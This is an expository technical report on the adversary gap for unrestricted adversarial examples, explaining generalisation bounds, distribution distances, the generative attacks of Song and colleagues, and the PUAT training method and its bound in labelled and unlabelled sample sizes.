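# The adversary gap for unrestricted adversarial examples: how labelled and unlabelled sample sizes enter guarantees of robustness

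## Adversarial risk and what a generalisation bound says

An adversarial example is an input whose true label is clear to people but which an attacker has chosen to make a machine-learning classifier get it wrong. In the best-known kind, the attacker changes every pixel of an existing photograph slightly. An attacker with a generative model, a program that produces new images resembling those it learned from, needs no starting photograph and can search the images the model can produce. Developers can train a classifier to withstand these attacks, but the generator only approximates the real distribution of images, so generated attacks may do more or less harm than attacks built on the real distribution would. The adversary gap is the size of that difference.

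Theoretical results on the adversary gap, and on robustness generally, guarantee that with high probability some error is no larger than a bound that shrinks as the amount of training data grows. The bound may depend on the number of labelled examples, m, and the number of unlabelled examples, n. A labelled example is an image with its correct class, and an unlabelled example is an image alone. Understanding these guarantees requires a few tools from statistical learning theory.

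### Risk and adversarial risk

A classifier is a function h that takes an input x, here an image, and returns a label. A loss function scores the classifier's output against the true label y. The simplest is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Developers usually train with a smoother loss such as cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier assigns to the true label.

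Images and their labels come from an unknown distribution P. The risk R(h) of a classifier h is its expected loss on a fresh example from P; under the 0-1 loss, this is its long-run error rate. A developer can compute only the empirical risk, which is the average loss over the m available labelled examples. The generalisation gap is the difference between the risk and the empirical risk.

Adversarial risk puts an attacker between the world and the classifier. Write A(x) for the set of inputs that the attacker may substitute for x, including x itself. Then

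The adversarial risk R_adv(h) is the expected value, over (x, y) drawn from P, of the largest loss of h on any x′ in A(x), with the label still y.

Suppose a classifier reduces each image to a single number and answers "cat" if the number is above zero and "dog" if it is below. It misclassifies 2 of 100 images, and 60 of the 98 it gets right have numbers less than 0.1 away from zero. An attacker who can shift the number by 0.1 without changing what people see in the image can push those 60 across zero and leave the 2 existing mistakes alone, which raises the error rate on these images from 2% to 62%.

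Real networks show the same pattern more starkly. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained an ordinary network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and it classified 99.2% of the test digits correctly. A one-step attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, cut the accuracy to 6.4%. The network's estimated risk is 0.008, and its estimated adversarial risk is at least 0.936, because a stronger attack might have found errors that this one missed.

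### Adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues wrote the defender's task as a minimum over a maximum. The attacker maximises the loss in the inner problem, and the defender trains the classifier in the outer problem by choosing parameters that minimise the expected loss under that attack. In practice, a developer attacks each image in a batch using the network's current parameters, adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the attacked images, and repeats this with the next batch.

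How well this works depends on the inner step. The one-step attack, known as the fast gradient sign method, moves every pixel by the full allowance in whichever direction raises the loss to first order. Projected gradient descent, the multi-step attack, takes many smaller steps and pulls the image back into the allowed set after each. Networks trained against the one-step attack with a large allowance became robust to that attack but not to the multi-step one. Training against the multi-step attack gave an MNIST network with 98.8% accuracy on clean digits and 89.3% under the strongest attack tested. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the corresponding figures were 87.3% and 45.8%. Network size also mattered, as very small networks trained against the multi-step attack assigned every image to one class.

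A low true maximum is a guarantee against every attack in the allowed set. But no attack algorithm is certain to reach that maximum, so developers minimise a stand-in for adversarial risk, as Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. A network may become hard for one attack to search without becoming any more robust. Uesato and colleagues used gradient-free attacks to reduce the accuracy of several recently proposed defences to nearly zero.

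### Hoeffding's inequality

How far can an average over m examples stray from the expectation it estimates? Wassily Hoeffding gave the standard answer in 1963. Fix a classifier h before seeing any data, suppose that its loss always lies between 0 and b, and draw m examples independently from P. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(h) ≤ empirical risk of h + b · √( ln(1/δ) / (2m) ).

*User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) gives a proof in a few lines. To bound the probability that the risk exceeds the empirical risk by more than s, the proof multiplies the difference by tm, for some positive t, and takes the exponential. By Markov's inequality, the probability that this exponential exceeds exp(tms) is at most its mean divided by exp(tms). Because the examples are independent, the mean splits into m factors, each at most exp(t²b²/8). With the best choice of t,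 the probability is at most exp(−2ms²/b²). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for s gives the square root above.

The factor b is the range of the loss, and it multiplies the whole term. The 0-1 loss has b = 1. Cross-entropy capped at 5 has b = 5, which makes the term five times as large, so it takes 25 times as much data to bring the term down to the same size. Cross-entropy without a cap has no finite b, so the inequality in this form does not apply to it.

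The probability δ is the share of samples for which one is willing to let the bound fail. The bound loosens slowly as δ shrinks, because δ enters through the square root of a logarithm. With m = 1,000 and b = 1, the term containing δ is 0.039 at δ = 0.05 and 0.083 at δ = 0.000001.

Greater precision, by comparison, takes much more data. Because 2m is under the square root, halving the term requires four times as many examples. At δ = 0.05, the term falls from 0.039 with 1,000 examples to 0.019 with 4,000 and 0.010 with 16,000.

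The bound assumes that the examples are independent, which a thousand near-copies of one photograph are not. Without independence, the sample average need not approach the expectation, however large m becomes. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, cautions that the probability in the bound refers to the draw of the sample, since the risk of a fixed classifier is a fixed number. The bound guarantees that few samples give an average that understates the risk by more than the stated term.

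Hoeffding's inequality has to cover every possible distribution, so it is usually loose for any particular one. For example, it bounds the chance of eight or more heads in ten tosses of a fair coin by 0.165, but the exact chance is 56/1024, or about 0.055.

### Choosing with the help of the data

Most of the difficulty of learning theory begins with the seemingly technical condition that h is chosen before the data are seen. Suppose 1,000 "classifiers" ignore the image and toss a fair coin to decide between cat and dog, so each has a risk of exactly 0.5. We test them all on the same ten labelled images and keep the best.

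Each of them makes at most one mistake with probability 11/1024. Among 1,000, the chance that none does this well is about 0.00002, so the winner will almost certainly have an empirical risk of 0.1 or less. With m = 10 and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's term is 0.387, so someone who applies the inequality to the winner will conclude that its risk is at most 0.487. That conclusion is false almost every time, although the guarantee should fail at most one time in twenty.

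The inequality holds for any single coin-tosser, but selecting the winner picks out exactly those rare cases in which the sample overstates someone's ability. A trained network is like the winner, because training picks its parameters to do well on the sample.

One repair is the union bound: the probability that at least one of K bad events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Allow each of the K candidates a failure probability of δ/K, and the chance that any of them fails is at most δ. Putting δ/K in place of δ in Hoeffding's inequality turns ln(1/δ) into ln(K/δ). So with probability at least 1 − δ, for all K candidates at once,

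R(h) ≤ empirical risk of h + b · √( ln(K/δ) / (2m) ).

A guarantee that holds for every member of a class at once is called uniform convergence, so it covers the winner whatever rule selected it. For the coin-tossers, the term rises to 0.704, and a winner with one mistake gets a bound of 0.804. The bound is now correct but vacuous, meaning that it is no lower than a value known without any data, here the coin-tosser's error rate of one half.

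With more examples the price of choosing looks modest. The values below are for b = 1 and δ = 0.05.

| Labelled examples m | K = 1 | K = 1,000 | K = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.039 | 0.070 | 0.092 |
| 4,000 | 0.019 | 0.035 | 0.046 |
| 16,000 | 0.010 | 0.018 | 0.023 |

Held-out data are so useful because they keep K, the number of candidate networks in the bound, small. If a developer trains twenty networks and compares them on fresh images, K is 20, however many parameters each network has. On the training data, K must count every network that training could have produced, and Alquier notes that the bound only helps while K stays well below the exponential of m, the number of examples. A network with a million parameters, each stored in 32 bits, is one of 2 to the power 32,000,000 possible networks. With 50,000 training examples, the term in the bound that depends on K comes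 to about 15, which is uninformative because the 0-1 loss never exceeds 1. Theorists therefore replace K with measures of how flexibly a class can fit data, such as VC dimension and Rademacher complexity.

All of this carries over to adversarial risk with one substitution. If a loss lies between 0 and b, so does the largest loss that an attacker can cause, and both inequalities hold with the worst-case loss in place of the ordinary one. For a fixed classifier, or a finite list of them, estimating adversarial risk takes no more examples than estimating risk. The extra cost appears with infinite classes, where the generalisation gap under attack can be much larger than without one, as Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021), in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, observe. They also raise a practical obstacle: nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly for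 a deep network, so the empirical adversarial risk is itself hard to know. A weak attack returns too low a figure, and adding Hoeffding's term to a figure that is too low does not give a valid upper bound. (Their phrase "adversarial gap" means the difference between risk and adversarial risk, which is a different quantity from the adversary gap.)

### Distances between distributions

Hoeffding's inequality compares a sample with the distribution it came from, but comparing a generator with the real world requires a distance between two distributions. Suppose half of all real pictures show cats and half show dogs, while a generator produces 80% cats and 20% dogs.

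The total variation distance (TV) between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, or half the integral when the distributions have densities. Here it is (0.3 + 0.3)/2 = 0.3. It is 0 for equal distributions and 1 for disjoint ones, and it equals the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. For a loss between 0 and b, the expected losses under the two distributions differ by at most b times the TV. A classifier that gets every cat wrong and every dog right reaches this limit, with an error rate of 0.5 on the real pictures and 0.8 on the generated ones.

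The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, weighted by the first distribution. From the real pictures to the generated ones it is 0.5·ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5·ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.223. In the other direction it is 0.193, so KL is not symmetric and therefore not a distance in the ordinary sense. If the generator never produced a dog, the divergence from the real pictures to the generated ones would be infinite, while the TV would be 0.5.

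Pinsker's inequality connects the two:

TV ≤ √( KL / 2 ).

In the example the right-hand side is 0.334 in one direction and 0.310 in the other, both slightly above the true TV of 0.3. A theorist can use the inequality to turn a bound on the KL divergence into a statement about losses. The inequality is uninformative when the distributions are far apart, because the right-hand side reaches 1 at KL = 2 and TV can never exceed 1. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) recommends the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality for that range, TV ≤ √(1 − exp(−KL)), which stays below 1 for every finite divergence.

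KL divergence can also give a tighter bound than Hoeffding's inequality. Seldin shows that for a fixed classifier, with probability at least 1 − δ, the KL divergence between the observed and true error rates, each treated as a two-outcome distribution, is at most ln(1/δ)/m. Applying Pinsker's inequality to this bound gives Hoeffding's inequality, so the familiar 1/√m comes partly from the method of proof. Without that step, the bound can be much tighter for a classifier that makes few mistakes. Zero errors on 1,000 examples at δ = 0.05 limit the risk to about 0.003, whereas Hoeffding's inequality gives 0.039.

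### What an unlabelled example can tell a learner

A labelled example shows that an input like x occurs and that its class is y, while an unlabelled example shows only that such an input occurs. With enough unlabelled examples, a learner can find out which kinds of image are common and where there are empty regions through which a boundary between classes might run.

Unlabelled examples alone cannot show which class an input belongs to, however many there are. Suppose the inputs fall into two well-separated clumps. The left clump may be all cats and the right all dogs, or the reverse, or each clump may contain both. The unlabelled data look the same in every case. If each clump holds a single class, one label from each is enough to classify every input, but unlabelled data cannot test whether each clump holds a single class.

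Part of robustness can be measured without labels, though, because whether an attacker can change a classifier's prediction on an image does not depend on the image's true class. Under the 0-1 loss, the adversarial risk is at most the ordinary risk plus the share of inputs on which some allowed attack changes the prediction. For a fixed classifier and an exact search over attacks, Hoeffding's inequality applies to that share with n in place of m. At δ = 0.05 for each estimate, 100,000 unlabelled images determine the share to within 0.004, while 100 labelled images determine the ordinary risk only to within 0.12.

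## Unrestricted adversarial examples and the adversary gap

Most research on robustness lets the attacker change an image x by at most a budget ε in some norm, for example by at most ε in any pixel. An adversarial example made from an observed image in this way is called restricted.

An unrestricted adversarial example need not lie near any observed image. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a stop sign. A restricted attacker puts stickers on the existing sign, while an unrestricted attacker can replace it with a new sign in another font or size, as long as people still read it as a stop sign.

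### Searching a generator for mistakes

Song and colleagues consider the set of all images that look realistic to people, each with a true label given by an "oracle", in practice human judgement. An unrestricted adversarial example is any image in this set that the classifier labels differently from the oracle. A restricted example must also lie within ε of a test image that has the same true label and is correctly classified, so every restricted example is also an unrestricted one.

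Nobody can list all realistic images, so Song and colleagues approximate the set with a generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, a generator turns random noise into images, a discriminator learns to distinguish these from real images, and the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. Their generator takes a noise vector z and a label y, and returns an image g(z, y) that should belong to class y. They train an auxiliary classifier alongside it to predict the labels of real and generated images.

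Suppose the attacker wants an image of a 3 that the target classifier labels as an 8. The attacker draws a random noise vector z⁰ and then adjusts z to minimise a weighted sum of three terms. The first is the negative log of the probability that the target classifier assigns to "8" for g(z, 3). The second penalises the distance between z and z⁰, since otherwise every search might end at the same image. The third is the negative log of the probability that the auxiliary classifier assigns to "3", which keeps the image looking like a 3. In a variant, the attacker also adds a little noise to the finished image.

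An attacker who slightly changes an existing image can assume that its label stays the same, but an image made from scratch has no original label. Song and colleagues therefore had five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdwork site, label each image, and took the majority answer. Workers could also answer that the image showed no valid class. On ordinary MNIST digits, the majority agreed with the true label 99.6% of the time.

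The first targets were two certified defences. These are training methods that come with a proof that, for particular images, no perturbation up to a maximum size can change the classifier's answer. On MNIST with a maximum size of 0.1, the proofs guaranteed that perturbation attacks could succeed at most 35.0% of the time against one defence and 5.8% against the other. The generated attacks succeeded 86.6% and 88.8% of the time, respectively, which doesn't contradict the proofs because they cover only small perturbations.

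Song and colleagues then attacked adversarially trained networks on SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and CelebA, which contains photographs of faces that the classifier sorted by gender.

| Adversarially trained network | Accuracy without attack | Success of perturbation attack | Success of generated attack, no added noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.4% | 10.4% | 85.2% |
| SVHN | 96.3% | 59.9% | 84.2% |
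| CelebA | 97.3% | 20.5% | 91.1% |

The last two columns measure different things. For a perturbation attack, the success rate is the share of test images on which it works. For the generated attacks, only images that fool the classifier are counted, and the success rate is the share of these that people assign to the intended class. This rate does not measure how often a search from a random starting point finds a usable image. The generated attacks in the table also had to make the classifier give a particular wrong answer, while any wrong answer counted for the perturbation attacks.

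People could still often tell that the images were artificial. Song and colleagues paired each attack image on MNIST with a real digit and asked people to pick the artificial one. People were right 76.8% of the time for images made against one certified defence and 78.2% for the other, compared with 50% for guessing. For perturbation attacks with a budget large enough to succeed about as often, they were right 92.9% and 87.6% of the time. A generator can therefore produce images of the right class whose distribution differs from that of real images.

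### A definition that ordinary mistakes satisfy

*Provable Unrestricted Adversarial Training without Compromise with Generalizability* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) defines an unrestricted adversarial example for a well-trained classifier C as an image x̃ with true label y, drawn from the distribution P(x|y) of real images of class y, for which C(x̃) ≠ y.

An ordinary test image that the classifier gets wrong meets both conditions. The standard MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues had an accuracy of 99.2%, so it misclassified about 80 of the 10,000 test digits. All of these are unrestricted adversarial examples under this definition, although no attacker touched them. The term "well-trained" does not exclude them, because it sets no threshold. Any classifier with nonzero error on P has such examples, and the share of real images that qualify equals its ordinary risk. An attacker with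 a perfect generator would not need to search, because this network would misclassify about one in every 125 images drawn at random.

Song and colleagues' definition has the same consequence. Under either definition, the attacker only chooses the image. This report's definition of an adversarial example is narrower because it requires an attacker to have chosen the input.

This overlap with ordinary error helps explain why training on generated attacks might improve accuracy on clean images. If the attacks are realistic images that the classifier gets wrong, training on them amounts to training on more data from the real distribution. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) reports that robustness to adversarial examples on the data manifold, the thin region of image space where natural images lie, is closely related to ordinary generalisation. In *Robustness and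 Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training* (2021), training on generated adversarial examples raised accuracy on clean test images, while training on norm-bounded ones lowered it.

Zhang and colleagues treat restricted adversarial examples as a special case of unrestricted ones. This holds under the definition of Song and colleagues, which admits any image that people find realistic. It does not follow from a strict reading of the later definition, which requires a plausible draw from P(x|y). *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* found that regular adversarial examples leave the manifold. A photograph with a faint pattern of adversarial noise looks natural to people, but a camera would hardly ever produce it, so it does not meet that requirement.

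### Perturbing images that nobody has observed

Zhang and colleagues describe unrestricted adversarial examples as unobserved examples that have been imperceptibly perturbed. A training set, for instance, contains only a few of the cat pictures that could exist. A restricted attacker perturbs one of these, while an unrestricted attacker perturbs a cat picture that could have been in the training set but was not, so the result may be far from every training image. On this view, an unrestricted attacker needs a source of plausible new images and a way to perturb them.

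Their training method, Provable Unrestricted Adversarial Training (PUAT), uses four networks:

- The generator G makes an image from a noise vector and a label.
- The attacker A changes the noise vector so that the resulting image fools the classifier.
- The discriminator D scores pairs of an image and a label according to how real they seem.
- The classifier C is the network that PUAT is meant to make robust.

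To make an attack, PUAT takes a label y from the labelled training set and draws a noise vector z from a standard normal distribution. The generator maps these to G(z, y), which stands for an unobserved natural image. The attacker maps the same z and y to a new noise vector A(z, y), which the generator uses to produce G(A(z, y), y), the attacked version of the image, still with label y. The change from G(z, y) to G(A(z, y), y) need not be a small addition to each pixel, since changing the generator's noise can change the image's shapes or colours.

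The discriminator sees pairs from three sources. The m labelled examples are draws from the true distribution P. Generated images with their intended labels follow the generator's distribution P_G. The n unlabelled images, each with a pseudo-label from the classifier, follow a distribution P_C, in which the images are real but the labels are the classifier's. The discriminator learns to separate the first source from the other two, while G and C learn to make that impossible. The whole training problem is

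minimise over C and G, maximise over A and D: L_nat + λ·L_adv + γ·L_gan.

L_nat is the classifier's cross-entropy on the labelled examples, and L_adv is its cross-entropy on the attacked images G(A(z, y), y). L_gan is the discriminator's average score on true pairs, minus half the sum of its average scores on generated pairs and on pseudo-labelled pairs. The weights λ and γ are 10 and 0.03 on CIFAR-10. The unlabelled images enter this objective only through L_gan.

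At the best solution for L_gan, the equal mixture P_GC of P_G and P_C matches P. P_G may still differ from P, because the generator's and classifier's errors could cancel in the mixture. Zhang and colleagues rely on L_nat to bring P_C closer to P. Once P_C equals P, P_G must equal P too.

PUAT deliberately uses the attacker A to make images deceptive and the generator G to make them realistic, because Zhang and colleagues argue that these aims conflict within a single network. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) instead rewards one generator for doing both. A weakness of the separation is that matching P_G to P makes images realistic when their noise vectors are typical random draws, but the attacker may return an untypical vector. The generator may then produce a poor image or one of the wrong class. Song and colleagues used the penalty on distance from z⁰ and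 the human check to deal with this problem.

A generator may also miss some kinds of real image. To cover these, Zhang and colleagues add the classifier's loss on restricted attacks against real images as a fourth term in the objective.

### One mapping or a separate search for each image

PUAT's attacker is a single function that handles every image, whereas projected gradient descent runs a new search for each one. Does the attacker lose anything by committing to one function? Zhang and colleagues prove that in principle it does not. Let T be a mapping that moves each image by at most ε, and write ℓ(x, y; C) for the loss of classifier C on image x with label y. Then

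max over T of E_P[ ℓ(T(x), y; C) ] = E_P[ max over x̃ within ε of x of ℓ(x̃, y; C) ].

For any mapping T the attacker chooses, T(x) is within ε of x, so its loss is at most the largest loss within ε of x. Averaging over P shows that the left side cannot exceed the right. Conversely, if T sends each x to a point within ε of x where the loss is largest, its average loss equals the right side. For example, if three equally likely images have worst-case losses of 2, 0.5 and 1, the best mapping attains all three, for an average loss of about 1.17.

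The mapping may need to depend on the label. Suppose the same blurred image is sometimes labelled 3 and sometimes 8. The most harmful change pushes the image towards 8 when the label is 3 and towards 3 when the label is 8, but a mapping that takes only the image as input can make just one of these changes. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, therefore give the attacker one mapping per label. PUAT's attacker takes the label y as an input, which has the same effect.

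The other complication is that picking the worst point separately for each image might give a mapping so irregular that its expected loss is undefined. Pydi and Jog show that adversarial risk itself can be undefined for some classifiers unless one sets up the probability theory carefully. When the loss and the classifier are continuous, *Non-Asymptotic Bounds for Adversarial Excess Risk under Misspecified Models* (2023) proves that a well-behaved mapping reaches the worst case at every point. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) has a parallel result for an attacker who shifts the whole data distribution and is penalized by the squared distance the probability mass moves. Applying one mapping to the data again produces the worst distribution.

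The theorem is about the maximum loss over all mappings. A trained attacker network is only one such mapping, and it can reach only images the generator can make. Its loss may therefore be well below the maximum, just as a weak gradient attack understates adversarial risk.

### The adversary gap

The theorem lets one describe the strength of an unrestricted attack as an expected worst-case loss, and that expectation depends on where the starting images come from. PUAT's starting images come from P_G, while a real attacker's victims come from P. The adversary gap is the absolute difference:

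G_U = | E over P_G of max ℓ(x̃, y; C) − E over P of max ℓ(x̃, y; C) |,

where each maximum runs over the images x̃ within ε of x.

The classifier in the earlier example reduces each picture to one number, which an attacker can shift by 0.1. Its error rate under attack was 62% on real pictures. Suppose a generator favours clear, typical cats and dogs, so that only 30% of its pictures are already misclassified or can be made so by the attacker. Then G_U is 0.32, and a developer who tests only on generated pictures will think the error rate under attack is about half what it is on real ones.

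In defining the gap, Zhang and colleagues leave out the condition that x̃ lie within ε of x, "for simplicity". Taken literally, the omission destroys the quantity. If x̃ may be any image whatever, the largest loss for label y is some number M(y) that does not depend on x. The expectation then depends only on how often each label occurs, and for a finite set of classes

G_U = | Σ over y of (P_G(y) − P(y)) · M(y) |.

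The earlier generator produces 80% cats instead of 50%. If M is 5 for cats and 4 for dogs, G_U is |0.3 · 5 − 0.3 · 4| = 0.3. If the generator produced cats and dogs in the right proportions, G_U would be 0, even if every picture were random noise. PUAT copies its labels from the labelled training set, so its proportions match that sample exactly, and the gap as literally defined would be close to zero before any training.

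The literal version also makes the notion of an attack meaningless. Because it allows "any image whatever", a clear photograph of a dog would count as an attack on the label "cat", and a perfect classifier would incur a large loss for correctly answering "dog".

Limiting the attacker to realistic images of class y removes the absurd attacks, but the problem remains because that set also depends only on y. The gap can compare generated images with real ones only if the attacker's options depend on the starting image, so the budget ε stays in the definition from here on. G_U therefore measures bounded perturbations of real and generated images, and the attack is unrestricted only in that it may start from an image nobody has observed.

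### From generated attacks to real ones

The gap is useful because it carries a guarantee from the generator's distribution to the real one. For any two numbers a and b, a is at most b plus the absolute difference between them. With the two expected worst-case losses as a and b, this gives

adversarial risk under P ≤ adversarial risk under P_G + G_U.

In the example, 0.62 ≤ 0.30 + 0.32. The developer can make the first term on the right small by training against generated attacks, and can measure it easily because the generator can supply any number of fresh pictures after training. With a million of them, a loss between 0 and 1 and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's term is about 0.001, provided that the inner maximisation can be solved exactly. More generated pictures will not reduce G_U, because they contain no information about how P_G differs from P. Only real data can provide that information, which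 is why Zhang and colleagues bound the gap by an expression in m and n.

Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021) give an earlier result of the same form in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*. They split the robustness on real images of a classifier trained only on synthetic images into three parts: its robustness on the synthetic sample, a penalty for generalising from that sample to the generator's whole distribution, and a penalty for the shift from the generator's distribution to the real one. They measure robustness as the average distance from an image to the nearest input that the classifier gets wrong. If real and generated data have the same label proportions, the shift penalty is at most the conditional Wasserstein distance between them, which is the average distance one has to move the images of each class to turn one distribution into the other. This bound holds for any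 classifier because moving an image changes its distance to the nearest mistake by at most the distance moved.

Sehwag and colleagues thus bound a quantity closely related to G_U, but real and generated images can have the same average distance to the nearest misclassified input and still differ in worst-case loss. Suppose every real image is 0.2 away from such an input, while half the generated images are 0 away and half are 0.4 away. Both averages are 0.2, but an attacker with a budget of 0.1 fools the classifier on half of the generated images and none of the real ones, so G_U is 0.5 under the 0-1 loss.

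Sehwag and colleagues also found that a small network could tell real images from synthetic ones with nearly 100% accuracy for every generator they selected. The adversary gap may still be small, because it depends only on the average worst-case loss of one classifier, which can be similar on two sets of images that are easy to tell apart.

The adversary gap is between two distributions, so it would remain even if the developer had infinitely many images from the generator. It is different from the generalisation gap, which is between a sample and the distribution it was drawn from and is present even when the generator is perfect.

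A small adversary gap also does not mean that a classifier is robust. If an attacker can fool a classifier on every image, real or generated, the classifier's adversarial risk under the 0-1 loss is 1 on both distributions, so G_U is 0. Mądry's standard MNIST network comes close on real digits, with an adversarial risk of at least 0.936. If its risk on generated digits were also at least 0.936, the gap could not exceed 0.064. A good generator may make it likely that a small gap occurs alongside high adversarial risk. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) shows that if a smooth, high-dimensional generator closely approximates the data, every classifier has small adversarial examples in expectation.

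The absolute value also hides which attack is stronger. Zhang and colleagues write that reducing G_U gives a stronger adversary for training. This is true when generated attacks do less harm than real ones, as in the cat and dog example. But if the generator makes mostly ambiguous pictures, generated attacks do more harm than real ones, and closing the gap weakens the training attacks.

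## How the bound on the adversary gap is derived

The adversary gap cannot be computed directly because the true distribution P is unknown. Zhang and colleagues instead bound it using the losses that PUAT minimises, a few quantities that depend on the trained networks, and two terms that shrink as m and n grow.

Zhang and colleagues posted their paper in January 2023 and revised it in May 2024. The first version analysed only the optimum that training would reach with unlimited data. Its discriminator loss used logarithms of the discriminator's output, which are unbounded. The revision adds the theorems containing m and n. It uses the discriminator's output directly and assumes it lies between −1 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality can bound the error in its sample averages.

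Each step of the proof compares distributions over picture-label pairs. Suppose all cat pictures are alike, all dog pictures are alike, and half of all real pictures show cats and half show dogs. The generator makes half its pictures for the label "cat" and half for "dog", but one in five of the pictures it makes for "dog" shows a cat. The classifier labels every dog picture correctly but labels a cat picture "dog" with probability 0.2. The distributions are as follows, where P_GC is the equal mixture of P_G and P_C.

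| Pair | P | P_G | P_C | P_GC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat picture, label "cat" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.45 |
| Cat picture, label "dog" | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Dog picture, label "dog" | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.45 |

### From the gap to a distance

Write w(x, y) for the worst-case loss at a pair, with the attacker limited to the budget ε. Then

G_U = | ∫ (P_G − P) · w | ≤ ∫ |P_G − P| · w.

Pairs to which P and P_G give the same probability contribute nothing to the last integral. Let B_1 be the largest value of w among the remaining pairs. Since the integral of |P_G − P| is twice the total variation distance,

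G_U ≤ 2 · B_1 · TV(P, P_G).

In the example, correctly labelled cats have the same probability under the generator as in the real world, so B_1 excludes the harm an attacker can do to them. Real images vary continuously, and a generator is unlikely to match their density exactly anywhere, so in practice B_1 is close to the largest worst-case loss over all images.

If the worst-case loss never exceeds 5, the example gives G_U ≤ 2 · 5 · 0.1 = 1. The factor 2 is unnecessary for a nonnegative loss, because the averages of such a loss under two distributions differ by at most its maximum times the TV. The gap in the example is therefore at most 0.5.

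### Bringing in the classifier

PUAT's discriminator compares P with the mixture P_GC, and never with P_G alone. To use what the discriminator learns, Zhang and colleagues write the generator's error as

P_G − P = ½(P_G − P_C) + (P_GC − P).

Taking absolute values, integrating and halving gives

TV(P, P_G) ≤ ½ TV(P_G, P_C) + TV(P, P_GC).

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.15, and the true distance is 0.1. Exchanging G and C leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so it also bounds TV(P, P_C), the distance between the true labels and the classifier's.

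The distance between P_G and P_C matters because the errors of the generator and the classifier can cancel in the mixture. Suppose a blurred digit is equally likely to be a 3 or an 8. If the generator pairs this image with "3" 70% of the time and the classifier gives "3" a probability of 30%, the mixture gives the correct 50% even though both components are wrong. In *Triple Generative Adversarial Networks*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2019) describe the three-network model that PUAT extends and add losses to rule out such solutions.

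### The generator against the classifier

By Pinsker's inequality, half of TV(P_G, P_C) is at most √KL(P_G‖P_C) / (2√2). This divergence is closely related to the classifier's loss. P_C gives a pair the probability P(x) · P_C(y|x), where P_C(y|x) is the probability that the classifier assigns to label y for image x. It follows that

E over P_G of −log P_C(y|x) = KL(P_G‖P_C) + R_2*,

where R_2* is the expected value, under P_G, of log( P(x) / P_G(x, y) ).

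The left-hand side is the classifier's cross-entropy on generated images before any attack. R_2* does not depend on the classifier. If the generated images, taken without their labels, have the same distribution as real ones, R_2* is the average uncertainty about the label of a generated image, and no classifier can have a lower cross-entropy. Otherwise, R_2* is smaller by the KL divergence from the generated images to the real ones. In the example, the cross-entropy is 0.2725 and R_2* is 0.2502, so the KL divergence between P_G and P_C is 0.0223. Pinsker's inequality then limits TV(P_G, P_C) to 0.106, close to the true value of 0.1.

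PUAT minimises the loss on attacked images, L_adv, which at the attacker's best is at least as large as the loss on the same images without an attack. Zhang and colleagues therefore replace the cross-entropy with L_adv and obtain

KL(P_G‖P_C) ≤ max over A of L̂_adv − R_2*.

The hat marks an average over samples, here generated images, which take only computing time to produce. If PUAT draws |Z| noise vectors for each of its m labels and treats the resulting m|Z| images as independent, the Hoeffding term has 2m|Z| under its square root and goes to zero as |Z| grows.

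Using the attacked loss makes the bound looser, especially when the attack is strong. If an attacker raises the average loss in the example from 0.27 to 0.77, this part of the bound on TV(P, P_G) rises from 0.05 to 0.26, although P, P_G and P_C have not changed. The loss on unattacked images would give a tighter bound, but Zhang and colleagues use L_adv to connect the bound to training, which reduces that loss.

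### The lemma on the mixture

The distance TV(P, P_GC) brings in the real data. Write D(x, y) for the discriminator's score. In terms of these scores, PUAT's GAN loss is

L_gan = ∫ (P − P_GC) · D.

The best discriminator scores 1 wherever P is larger and −1 wherever P_GC is larger. Its loss is exactly 2 · TV(P, P_GC), which is 0.2 in the example. A trained network may do worse, so the distance estimated from its loss can be too small. The lemma therefore allows for an imperfect discriminator.

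Zhang and colleagues apply Pinsker's inequality in both directions and average the results:

TV(P, P_GC)² ≤ ¼ KL(P‖P_GC) + ¼ KL(P_GC‖P) = ¼ ∫ (P − P_GC) · log(P/P_GC).

Each divergence alone weights the logarithm by a single distribution, but their sum weights it by the difference P − P_GC, just as L_gan weights D. Adding and subtracting D splits the right-hand side into

¼ ∫ (P − P_GC) · ( log(P/P_GC) − D ) + ¼ L_gan.

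The integral here measures how badly the discriminator's score approximates the log ratio of the two distributions. Zhang and colleagues bound it by its worst case. The difference |P − P_GC| is at most P + P_GC, which integrates to 2, and the expression in brackets is never larger in size than b, the largest log ratio plus 1. The integral with its factor of ¼ is therefore at most b/2, and

TV(P, P_GC)² ≤ b/2 + ¼ L_gan.

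The paper defines b as max log(P/P_GC) + 1, but the argument requires the absolute value of the logarithm, which is infinite for any pair that only one of the two distributions can produce.

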